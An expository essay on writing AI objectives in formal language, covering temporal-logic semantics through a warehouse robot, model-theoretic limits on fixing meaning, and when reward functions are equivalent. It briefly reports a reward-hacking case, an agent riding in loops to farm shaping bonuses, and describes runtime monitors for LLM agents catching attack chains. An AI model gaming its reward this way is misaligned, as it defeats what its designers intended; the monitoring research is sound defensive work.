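# Stating AI objectives in formal language so that developers and evaluators read them the same way

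## Formal objectives and what it means to read one identically

A formal objective is a goal or constraint for an AI system written in mathematics, logic or code. One example is a formula that is either true or false for every possible run of a robot, unlike an ordinary instruction such as "Drive carefully around people". Another is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour so that the agent can try to maximise the total. Van Lamsweerde's 2000 survey, *Formal Specification*, dates the practice of formal specification to the late 1940s, when Alan Turing observed that annotating a program with properties of its states made the program easier to reason about. Logics for behaviour over time entered computer science in the 1970s, and robotics and machine learning later adopted them.

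A formal objective has at least two users, a developer who writes it or trains a system to meet it, and an evaluator, inside or outside the developer's organisation, who judges whether the system met it. If they disagree about what behaviour the formula permits, the evaluator can report a failure where the developer sees a success, even though neither has made a logical error. Whether a formal statement can mean the same thing to both depends first on what gives it meaning.

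### Grammar and meaning

Van Lamsweerde requires a formal language to have not only precision but also a syntax (rules for which sentences are well formed), a semantics (rules for interpreting them) and a proof theory (rules for inferring further facts from them). The semantics matters most here, and Wing (1990), in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, makes it exact by defining a formal specification language as a triple ⟨Syn, Sem, Sat⟩. Syn is the set of well-formed statements, Sem is a set of objects that the statements could describe, such as programs or sequences of events, and Sat is the relation that specifies which objects satisfy which statements.

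A statement's denotation is the set of everything ticked in its row. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the formula "r = −1 or r ≥ 1", which denotes the assignments that make r either −1 or a positive integer. Wing calls a specification unambiguous if and only if Sat maps it to exactly one such set. As she notes, this means that no language incorporating English is formal. A diagram can be formal if a rule fixes what its boxes and arrows mean.

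For a system that acts over time, the objects in Sem are traces. A trace is the sequence of states that the system passes through. A predicate, usually called an atomic proposition in texts on temporal logic, is a basic term, such as "near", that is true or false in each state. Temporal logic adds operators for order in time, and its most common version is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Tripakis (2019) states in his lecture notes, *Temporal logic, LTL*, that every LTL formula defines a property, and that a property is a set of infinite behaviours. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) apply the same idea to machine learning in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*. They train a simulated robot on a temporal-logic objective and treat the specification as the set of trajectories that satisfy the formula.

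### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries goods through a warehouse where people also work, and its developer gives it this objective:

G(near implies (slow U not-near)) and F(dock)

Here "near" is true when a person is near the robot, "slow" when the robot is moving slowly or standing still, and "dock" when it is at its charging dock. G means "always", so what follows it must hold at every step. F means "eventually", so what follows it must hold at some step, now or later. U means "until". In English, the objective is roughly "whenever a person is near, go slowly until nobody is near, and get to the dock at some point."

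A short trace shows the operators at work.

| Step | near | slow | dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 and every later step | no | no | yes |

F(dock) holds because the robot is at the dock from step 4. G(not-near) would fail on this trace because a person is near at steps 1 and 2. The first half of the objective needs a check at each step. At step 0 nobody is near, and an "implies" statement with a false left side counts as true. At step 1 somebody is near, so "slow U not-near" has to hold there. It does, because the robot is slow at steps 1 and 2 and nobody is near at step 3. The same reasoning applies at step 2, and nobody is near from step 3 on, so the formula accepts the trace. If the robot were not slow at step 2, the formula would reject the trace, whatever the robot did afterwards.

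The formula "slow U not-near" also requires the person to leave, which is less obvious. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard definition of "until", often called strong until: the right-hand side must hold at some step, and the left-hand side must hold at every step before that. Suppose a robot creeps to its dock and stays there, always slow, while somebody works beside it forever. The robot has reached the dock and never moved fast near anyone, but the run violates the formula. In English, "go slowly until she has gone" does not imply that she will go.

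One can bring this demand into the open by rewriting the objective:

G(near implies slow) and G(F(not-near)) and F(dock)

The new formula accepts exactly the same traces as the old one. If a person is near at some step, the "until" in the old formula requires the robot to be slow at that step and somebody-free space around it at some later step. Conversely, if the robot is slow whenever somebody is near, and every such period ends, then it stays slow until the first step with nobody near, which is all that "until" requires. The middle part, G(F(not-near)), constrains the people in the warehouse at least as much as it constrains the robot. A developer could easily write the old formula without noticing this.

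### When two readings are the same

A party's reading of a specification is the set of behaviours they take it to accept. The developer and the evaluator read it identically when their sets are equal. A behaviour that is in one set but not the other is called a distinguishing case, and a single one shows that the readings differ. The docked robot with a permanent neighbour is a distinguishing case between the formula's denotation and its casual English reading.

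Reading an objective identically is a demanding standard, because two readings can give the same verdict on every recorded run and still differ on a future one. An evaluator who checks ten thousand logs may find a run on which the readings differ, but finding none does not prove that they are identical.

Two formulas can be written differently and still be read identically, as the two robot formulas above show. "A and A" and "A", for example, are different formulas with the same meaning. Dai and colleagues use one sign for two formulas that are the same text and another for two that have the same denotation. Notation also varies between software tools. *Common input and output options for LTL/PSL formulas*, part of the documentation for Spot, a library for handling temporal-logic formulas, lists one formula in the notations of several programs. The formula is G(a -> (b R !c)) in Spot and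 [](a -> (b V !c)) in the model checker Spin.

Identical text is not sufficient either. According to the same documentation, Spot groups "a U b U c" as a U (b U c), while Spin groups it as (a U b) U c. Take a trace on which only a is true at the first step and only c is true ever after. The formula holds under Spot's grouping, because c holds from the second step and a holds before that. It fails under Spin's grouping, because "a U b" would have to hold at the first step and b never comes true. A developer and an evaluator using different tools could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same run from exactly the same formula. Parentheses remove this ambiguity but not every difference in meaning, since, as Wing remarks, two languages with the same statements and the same objects may still have different satisfies relations.

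A developer and an evaluator can read a formula identically and both be wrong. For example, both may think "until" lets the person stay forever, when the formal semantics requires the person to leave eventually. Their mistake causes trouble when a third party reads the formula correctly or when one of them runs it through a standard tool. A formal semantics is useful partly because people can check their readings against it.

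### What developers and evaluators do with a formula

A developer may train an agent on the formula. In the simplest version of Brozovich and colleagues' set-up, each complete run earns a reward according to whether it satisfies the formula, and training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected reward. The usual technique first turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the run's progress. Brozovich and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict whether an unfinished run will go on to satisfy the formula, and feed what it has learned to the agent. In both versions somebody has to label runs as satisfying or violating the formula, and the agent learns from the reading of the formula that those labels reflect.

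Logic is attractive partly because reward functions are hard to write for tasks such as patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives this example, where a numerical reward may fail to match the true objective, and prefers logic as "concise and intuitive to humans". Logic is clearly concise, but whether readers find it intuitive is an empirical question, and the reading experiments give some reason to doubt that they do.

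A developer can also use planning instead of training. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes methods that generate a robot's movements from a formula, typically with a proof that the movements satisfy the formula as long as the model of the robot and its surroundings is right. Another option is to check a finished design with a model checker, which either confirms that the design meets the formula or returns a behaviour that breaks it.

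An evaluator can use the formula to generate test cases, to decide whether the system passes them, and to monitor the system as it runs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that treats a conversation with a language model as a trace, maps its messages to predicates, and checks the result against safety policies. An evaluator can also use the formula to audit old records.

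In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) compared how four monitoring programs applied the same formal rules. They took logs of language-model agents that send mail, move money and delete files, and replayed them against rules such as "every destructive action needs an earlier approval". Their own reference monitor flagged 347 of 483 recorded attack chains. The three other monitors, one developed independently and one with a machine-checked proof of its correctness, flagged the same 347. This is the agreement one would hope to see from a shared semantics, though it is an easy case because the rules are simple and have no time limits.

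In the same study, however, the results also depended on how software labelled tool calls before any formula applied. It used keyword matching to label calls as "approved" or "destructive". The string "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched unrelated tool names from the messaging service Slack, and some read-only lookups were labelled as approvals or financial actions. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the matching, without changing the formulas, the share of successful attacks that the rules caught on another benchmark, AgentDojo, rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and false alarms on harmless runs fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

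All of this work checks whether a system satisfies its specification, which engineers call verification. Validation checks whether the specification captures what its authors or users want. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, pairs each term with its traditional question, "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation. It adds that formal verification gives a full guarantee only under stated assumptions, and that the methods available in 2025 could not provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

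The robot can pass verification and fail validation. F(dock) sets no deadline, so a robot that wanders about for a year before docking satisfies it. Dai and colleagues would call the formula unsound relative to the warehouse's intent, since it admits behaviour that nobody wants. If the warehouse is content for the robot to sit at its dock beside a worker who never leaves, the formula is also incomplete, because it excludes behaviour the warehouse would accept. No program can settle either point alone, because only the user knows the intended set of behaviours, but a program can derive consequences and show them to people. Wing observes that when users prove something surprising from a specification, the specification may well be wrong.

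### Where readings part, and what formal language offers

Two parties can read the same objective differently if they assume different semantics, since one formula may accept different behaviour depending on whether traces end or run forever. They can also ground a predicate differently, linking a term such as "near" to different distances or sensors. A word like "fair" has competing formal definitions, and each party may choose a respectable one. Two careful people translating the same intention into a formula can produce formulas with different denotations. Readers can also misunderstand the formula itself, and *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports mistakes even among experts.

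People usually hope formal language will help because, as *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) states, natural language is inherently ambiguous, whereas a formal specification has a defined syntax and semantics, so people can analyse and check it rigorously. For grammar, this hope is well founded. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) cites an instruction from an existing dataset that tells a robot to keep away from one place, AP1, until it has reached another, AP2, and afterwards to "enter and remain there". "There" could mean either place. Anyone who writes the formula has to name one of them, so readers can see which was chosen, even if the choice is wrong.

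The second benefit is mechanical checking, and the matching verdicts on those 347 attack chains are a modest example. The third is that people can find exactly where two formulas disagree. Saha and colleagues do this by turning candidate formulas into automata and computing the traces on which the formulas differ. Suppose the evaluator of the warehouse robot had left out "until" and written the objective as G(near implies slow) and F(dock). A comparison of this kind could return a run that ends with the robot docked and slow and a person still beside it. The developer's formula rejects that run and the evaluator's accepts it, so the two can discuss whether a robot may stay at its dock next to somebody who does not leave.

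## What fixes the meaning of a formal symbol

The semantics of temporal logic gives G, F and U their meaning in the warehouse robot's objective, but it gives none to "near". The developer and the evaluator could add axioms, for instance that if A is near B, then B is near A. Each axiom would rule out some interpretations, but the question is whether enough axioms would rule out all but the intended one.

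Model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal symbols get their meaning, works with structures. A structure has a domain, which is a collection of objects, and an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each predicate and a set of pairs to each relation such as "faster than". A structure is a model of a theory if every sentence of the theory is true in it.

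### How far axioms can go

First-order logic is seriously limited because its variables range over the objects in the domain but not over sets of those objects. According to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox*, any first-order theory with infinite models has a model whose domain is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. By a companion theorem, the theory also has models of larger infinite sizes. So first-order axioms about an infinite subject cannot fix how many objects it contains.

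The usual axioms of set theory are first-order, and they prove Georg Cantor's theorem that the real numbers are uncountable. Yet if the axioms are consistent, they also have a countable model. *Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) explains why this is no contradiction. The formal sentence for "S is uncountable" means that no relation pairs the members of S one-to-one with the whole numbers. In the countable model, "relation" covers only the relations inside that model, and a suitable pairing exists only outside it. One mathematician could therefore have a countable model in mind and another an uncountable one, and they could accept exactly the same theorems.

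Arithmetic shows what a stronger logic adds. The first-order axioms include the basic facts about 0, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula: if the formula holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of every number. The intended model is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. We can find an unintended one by adding a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite number of these new axioms are true of the ordinary numbers if c is large enough. The compactness theorem states that a first-order theory has a model if every finite part of it has one, so the whole list has a model. In that model, all the original axioms are true, but c is larger than every ordinary number.

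Second-order logic allows variables for sets, so a single axiom can replace the list: any set of numbers that contains 0, and contains the next number after each of its members, contains every number. The set of things reachable from 0 in finitely many steps meets both conditions, so it contains every number, which rules out c. Any two models of the second-order axioms therefore match perfectly, 0 with 0 and each next number with the next. Logicians call such a matching an isomorphism, and they call a theory categorical if all its models are isomorphic. nLab's *Löwenheim-Skolem theorem* gives the real numbers as another subject with categorical second-order axioms, and notes that the theorem fails in second-order logic.

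The difference matters for an objective such as F(dock), which requires the robot to reach its dock after finitely many steps. The usual semantics ensures this by defining the steps of a trace as the ordinary whole numbers. If engineers described time by first-order axioms instead, those axioms would have models in which the robot docks only at a step like c, which nobody could reach by counting.

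Putnam does not think second-order logic settles the matter. The new axiom excludes c only if "any set" covers all the sets, and second-order formulas also have Henkin models, in which the set variables range over only some sets. The formalism does not determine which range is intended. Timothy Bays replied in 2001 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*) that a philosopher who asks for the full range of sets is explaining which semantics her axioms have, not adding another axiom for Putnam to interpret as he likes. This seems right, but her readers must then already understand "all sets" as she does.

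### Three sprinters

Two readers can have the same categorical theory and agree on its semantics but still disagree completely about what it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives an example with three sprinters. An adult tells his four-year-old niece, Maddy, that Bolt and Powell are Jamaican and Gatlin is not. Maddy has mixed up the men because they changed lanes, and she thinks "Jamaican" describes whoever is in the outside or middle lane.

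| Expression | What the adult means | What Maddy means |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "is Jamaican" | true of Bolt and Powell | true of Gatlin and Bolt |

Maddy misunderstands every word, yet she agrees with all three sentences. She takes "Bolt" to mean Gatlin, who is in the set she takes "Jamaican" to mean, so "Bolt is Jamaican" is true as she understands it. "Gatlin is not Jamaican" is also true for her, because she takes "Gatlin" to mean Powell, who is outside that set.

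Every sentence, not only these three, has the same truth value under Maddy's interpretation as under the adult's. Maddy's interpretation comes from the adult's by a permutation, in which each man takes the place of exactly one other: Gatlin replaces Bolt, Bolt replaces Powell, and Powell replaces Gatlin. If π(x) is the man who replaces x, then a name that stood for x now stands for π(x), and a predicate is now true of π(x) exactly when it was true of x. Relations change in the same way, pair by pair. A simple sentence such as "Bolt is Jamaican" therefore keeps its truth value. So do sentences built with "not", "and" and "or", which depend only on the truth of their parts. If x made "somebody is Jamaican" true before, π(x) does so now. "Everybody is Jamaican" also keeps its truth value, because the permutation leaves nobody out. Every longer sentence is built from these pieces, so its truth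 value stays the same too.

Three men can be arranged in six ways, counting the original, so the adult's interpretation has five rivals of this kind. Adding sentences does not rule out these rivals, because if the adult adds "Bolt is faster than Gatlin", reshuffling "faster than" in the same way keeps that sentence true as well. The theory can also be read as being about numbers instead of people, since it is true of 3, 4 and 5 if "Bolt" means 3, "Gatlin" means 4, "Powell" means 5 and "is Jamaican" means "is odd".

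Putnam's own example swaps cats and dogs, with matching changes to every other predicate. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) simplifies the formal argument in the appendix to Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). In another variant, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world and "mat" refers to trees, yet "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world. Adding sentences about what would have happened in other circumstances therefore doesn't fix what the words refer to. Observation doesn't entirely remove the problem either. Putnam shows that even if a theory's observational words apply correctly to every observable thing, what its remaining terms refer to can still vary from model to model.

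Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that this argument needs very little model theory. Given any model of a theory, one can make an isomorphic copy out of any large enough collection of objects, and the copy satisfies the same theory. Making a theory categorical therefore cannot fix what its symbols refer to, because categoricity only ensures that all the theory's models are isomorphic, and the permuted interpretations are all isomorphic to the original.

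PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* notes that Putnam meant the indeterminacy as an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone takes it to be. He did not believe that nobody can refer to cats. He had rejected the argument by 2015, but the reshuffling is mathematics and remains correct whatever one thinks about realism.

### Addition and quaddition

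Perhaps Maddy's trouble is that she has only heard sentences and has never had to use the words. But Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem about use itself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents as follows. Suppose somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quaddition, a function that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she ought to answer 5 if she means to keep using the word as before.

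Kripke calls the suggestion crazy, but it is hard to find a fact that refutes it. All her past sums fit both functions. She could cite a general rule she learned at school, but the sceptic can give its words a deviant meaning too. The sceptic also grants that she knows every fact about her past behaviour and her own mind, so the problem is not poor memory.

Even if she was disposed to answer 125 before anybody asked, that does not settle whether she meant addition, because her dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are too large for any human brain to add, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. Somebody who always forgets to carry will give 28 for 19 + 19. We want to count this as a wrong answer about addition, but if his dispositions fix what he means, it is a right answer about some other function.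 When a developer's results look odd, an evaluator has the same difficulty telling whether the developer misapplied the agreed rule or correctly applied a different one.

Addition and quaddition give different results for 68 + 57, so two people who meant different functions would find out when they reached that sum. Maddy and her uncle, by contrast, can exchange sentences about the sprinters forever without reaching a case that would reveal their misunderstanding.

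### What could fix meaning from outside the text

The obvious objection to Maddy's interpretation is that it connects "Bolt" to the wrong man. When her uncle uses the name, it traces back through other speakers to an occasion when somebody gave it to Bolt. Kripke and Putnam had both defended accounts of this kind, though Putnam notes that they assume somebody could single out the thing to be named in the first place. Other philosophers gave causation a larger role. On one version, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it, though Putnam worries that the dominant source of our beliefs about electrons may be textbooks. On any of these accounts, Maddy's interpretation is wrong, because Gatlin did not cause her uncle to use the name "Bolt".

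Putnam replies that this just adds more theory. The sentence "a name refers to the thing at the start of its causal chain" contains the words "refers" and "causal", and we can reinterpret those words along with the rest, so the sentence is also true under the permuted interpretation. We can do the same to any other constraint a philosopher writes down.

Lewis answers that the constraint requires an interpretation to conform to the actual causal relations, rather than to make a sentence about causation true. Similarly, a fence keeps sheep in a field even if people misread a notice describing it. Lewis also explains that Putnam seems to win the exchange because the sceptic can respond to any answer by asking how its words refer, and one must then either repeat oneself or start another round. A person can therefore give the correct answer and still lose the debate.

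Lewis's view is still disputed, so it is better to examine the argument for it than to say there is no reason to resist it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Resnik argued in 1987 that Putnam's retort works only if every condition we place on a model corresponds to a sentence the theory can express. Alfred Tarski's work on truth supplies a counterexample. "All the theory's sentences are true in this model" is a legitimate condition, but no consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic can define its own truth predicate. The encyclopedia reports a consensus that Lewis and Resnik are right, but leaves open whether more recent defences of Putnam succeed.

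Lewis's answer preserves reference, but it means that the document alone cannot fix what its symbols refer to. The causal relations have to exist, and describing them in the document does not create them. They also help much more with "Bolt" than with "plus", because nobody has causal contact with addition, only with people and machines that add. Their finite dispositions raise Kripke's problem again.

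Lewis preferred to constrain the referents. Some classes, such as things with the same electric charge, reflect real similarities in nature, while most are arbitrary collections. He proposed that the correct interpretation best balances making our theories true against assigning natural referents to our words. Naturalness comes in degrees. Cats are a less natural class than things with the same charge, but a far more natural one than a random assortment of cats, cherries and shoes. This constraint rules out most reshufflings. It also gives Lewis a reply to Kripke, since quaddition is a less natural meaning than addition because it switches to a different rule at 57.

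There are several doubts about whether naturalness can fix meaning. Paul Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. The blog post *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) discusses an objection from Tim Button and Jared Warren, who ask how creatures like us could have come to recognise nature's divisions. People who share a specification face a more mundane problem. "Within 150 centimetres" and "within 160 centimetres" are about equally natural, so the developer and the evaluator cannot use naturalness to decide which of them "near" means.

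Convention can fix the meaning of a formal symbol. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis defined a convention roughly as a regularity, such as driving on the left, that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where a different regularity would have served as well if everybody had followed it. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Against Magnetism* (2013) that Lewis never really held that naturalness fixes the meaning of words, and that his actual account of language gives reasons against it. Convention suits arbitrary choices such as 150 centimetres, because all that matters is that both parties choose the same one. It does not solve Kripke's problem, because people's past behaviour fits many regularities and something still has to determine which one they were following.

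The solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein appeals to the community. We say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and when his mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because we rely on other people, such as grocers, to add rather than quadd. But a community has also performed only finitely many sums. Critics such as Boghossian also ask what could settle whether Jones has met the community's standard if no fact settles what anyone means. These are serious problems for the solution as an account of what meaning is, but it seems about right as a description of how people check that they mean the same thing.

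### What two readers of one document need

Two people who share a document and the semantics of its logic can use the document to fix a structure. If one of them interprets "near" in a way that breaks the pattern in the axioms, some sentence will be false on that interpretation, and they can find it. The document alone does not fix what "near" refers to, so they also have to do something together, such as point at the same person or read the same instrument. Linking symbols to the world through sensors and learned concepts brings further difficulties. Even an objective written only in mathematics depends on a shared understanding of its logic.

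Putnam would object, rightly, that pointing also needs interpretation, but Maddy and her uncle do not have to refute every possible interpretation. If he asks her to take a towel to Bolt and she takes it to Gatlin, they have discovered the mistake. If she takes it to Bolt, and gets the other two right as well, they agree well enough for handing out towels.

The same goes for Kripke's problem when the cases are limited. Suppose that the warehouse records the distance to the nearest person in whole centimetres from 0 to 1,000, and that "near" depends on this number alone. The developer and the evaluator can write down a verdict for each of the 1,001 possible inputs and compare their lists. If the lists match, they agree on every distance the warehouse can record, without having to explain what makes it true that they mean one thing by "near" for all distances. If the warehouse then buys a sensor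 that reads up to 2,000 centimetres, their lists will not cover the 1,000 new distances.

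## Reward functions: what they leave open and when two are the same

The developer and the evaluator could settle what "near" means by comparing their verdicts on 1,001 distances. A reward function over finitely many states and actions is also a list, but checking that every number in two reward tables matches does not reliably show whether two people want the same behaviour from the robot. They may want different behaviour even when their tables are identical, or exactly the same behaviour when their tables are quite different.

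### What else the objective needs

Rewards become an objective only as part of a larger structure, the Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as a list of six things: the states, the actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy is a rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a run:

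G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Suppose the robot can either finish a small job now for a reward of 1 or start a larger job that brings a reward of 3 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, so the larger job is better. With a discount factor of 0.85, it is worth about 0.59, so the small job is better. The two jobs are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.896. A developer who assumes 0.9 and an evaluator who assumes 0.85 will disagree about which job the robot should choose, even if they agree on every reward.

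Engineers easily overlook the discount because they often choose it for convenience. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that the discount is formally part of the environment, but people typically pick a value that makes the learning algorithm workable.

The horizon, or run length, matters in the same way. If the evaluator scores runs of eight steps, they end before the reward of 3 arrives, whatever the discount. Starting states matter when one policy does better from the loading bay and another from the far aisle, because the average depends on how often runs start in each place. A policy that is best from every state stays best wherever runs start, so the choice of starting states affects the comparison mainly when training has produced a policy that falls short of this.

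The transition model is the least visible part. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by a fast route, which earns 10 if the parcel arrives intact and 0 if it breaks, or by a slow route, which always earns 7. On a dry floor, 90% of parcels survive the fast route, so it is worth 9 on average and the robot should take it. On a wet floor, only half survive, so it is worth 5 on average and the robot should take the slow route. A developer who pictures a dry floor and an evaluator who pictures a wet one will expect different behaviour from the same reward table.

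### Different tables for the same behaviour

Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding certain bonuses also preserves the ranking. Developers often want to add bonuses because a robot rewarded only for reaching its dock may wander for a long time before it learns anything. But carelessly chosen bonuses can lead to unintended behavior. One agent that was rewarded for progress towards a goal on a bicycle learned to ride in a loop and collect the rewards forever.

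Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of bonus in 1999, now known as potential-based shaping. Pick any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each state. Then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step's bonus counts for γ times as much, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step, which leaves this total after n steps:

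γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿ approaches zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot's actions do not affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. The ranking of policies is therefore unchanged, and the robot gains nothing overall by riding in loops.

This cancellation depends on the hidden parts of the objective. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the potential is 10 beside the dock and 0 elsewhere. If the evaluator adds up the discounted shaped rewards over only five steps, a run that ends beside the dock gets an extra 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, that later steps would have cancelled. If the evaluator scores endless runs but discounts them at 0.85, the terms also fail to cancel, and a robot that moves beside the dock on its first step and stays there gains about 3.3.

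Similarly, adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if every run goes on forever, since every policy gains the same total. But if runs end when the robot docks, an extra point per step gives the robot a reason to dock late. Skalse and colleagues' definition of shaping rules this out by requiring a potential of zero in states where runs end.

Skalse and colleagues also describe S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states (S′) of an action without changing the action's average reward. In the parcel example, a second developer could set the reward for the fast route to 9 whether or not the parcel breaks. On the dry floor, this doesn't change any policy's expected return. On the wet floor, the fast route's average reward is 5 under the first table but still 9 under the second, so the best route depends on which table is used.

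They prove that for any reward function and any two transition models, there is a redistributed version that is equivalent to the original under the first model but can have any average rewards under the second, for every state and action where the models differ. A reward function that a program learned in a simulator could therefore be perfect in the simulator and arbitrary in the real warehouse. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, but it still gives evaluators a good reason to ask which environment a developer had in mind when claiming that two reward functions are equivalent.

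### Agreeing on the best policy or on the whole ranking

A formula accepts or rejects each run, so two readings of it are the same when they accept the same runs. A reward function ranks policies instead, so one has to decide how much of the ranking two reward functions must share to count as the same. Skalse and colleagues choose an object that can be computed from a reward function, such as the set of best policies, and place two reward functions in the same equivalence class if they give the same object.

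In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved this in 2023, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites their result. The table compares this standard with a stricter one and a looser one.

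| What must stay the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| A given policy's expected return after each possible first action | S′-redistribution |
| The ranking of all policies | S′-redistribution, shaping, positive scaling |
| The set of best policies | All of these, and any other change that keeps exactly the same actions best in every state |

The loosest standard is enough if the robot is certain to learn a best policy. But suppose the developer values three routes at 10, 9 and 0, while the evaluator values them at 10, 0 and 9. Both rank the first route best. If training falls slightly short and the robot takes the second route, the result is nearly perfect by the developer's values but the worst possible by the evaluator's. Learning algorithms often fall short, so the 2022 paper on invariance suggests that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order.

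The same framework shows what an evaluator could learn by asking a developer which of two runs is better. If the developer always answers correctly, the evaluator learns only how the runs rank. For example, the evaluator might learn that a quick delivery beats a slow one and that a slow one beats a collision, but not how much risk of collision a quick delivery is worth. A developer who makes mistakes can reveal more. In a standard model of human error, people confuse two runs more often when their returns are close, so the evaluator can infer from the error rate how far apart the returns are. This relies on the strong assumptions that data is unlimited and that the developer's mistakes follow the model exactly.

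### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Two independently written reward functions will rarely be exactly equivalent, so it is useful to measure how much they differ. Subtracting one table of rewards from the other is a poor way to do this. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same. If the rewards are all close to zero, flipping their signs barely changes the numbers, yet it reverses the ranking.

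Comparing reward functions requires a pseudometric, a measure of distance that can be zero for two different objects. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this suits reward functions because two that assign different numbers can lead to the same best policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a pseudometric called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

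EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes shaping. To each R(s, a, s′) it adds the average of

γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If somebody has shaped R, the added terms contain the same potentials with opposite signs, so the shaping disappears. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions and takes the distance to be √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect opposition. Correlation takes no account of scale or of added constants, so EPIC ignores these as well as shaping.

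EPIC is convenient because it needs no transition model, but this also causes its main problems. It treats reward functions that differ only by S′-redistribution as different, and it counts rewards for impossible steps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on cases unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, uses the transition model. *STARC* shows that impossible steps can still affect DARD. It gives an example of two functions that assign zero reward to every possible step but have a positive DARD distance.

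STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures of the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences due to shaping and S′-redistribution. For each reward function R, one version computes a fixed policy's expected return V(s) from each state s, then replaces R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′. It divides each result by its overall size to remove scale, then measures the distance between the two. In a finite environment, this distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

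The more important difference concerns regret, which is the return you lose, measured by your own reward function, when someone optimises a different one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues reply that this limit depends on the size of the numbers in the table, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. For STARC, they prove limits relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that some change of policy would look acceptable by one function and lose a lot by the other. EPIC lacks the second guarantee because it can assign a positive distance to functions that rank policies identically in every environment.

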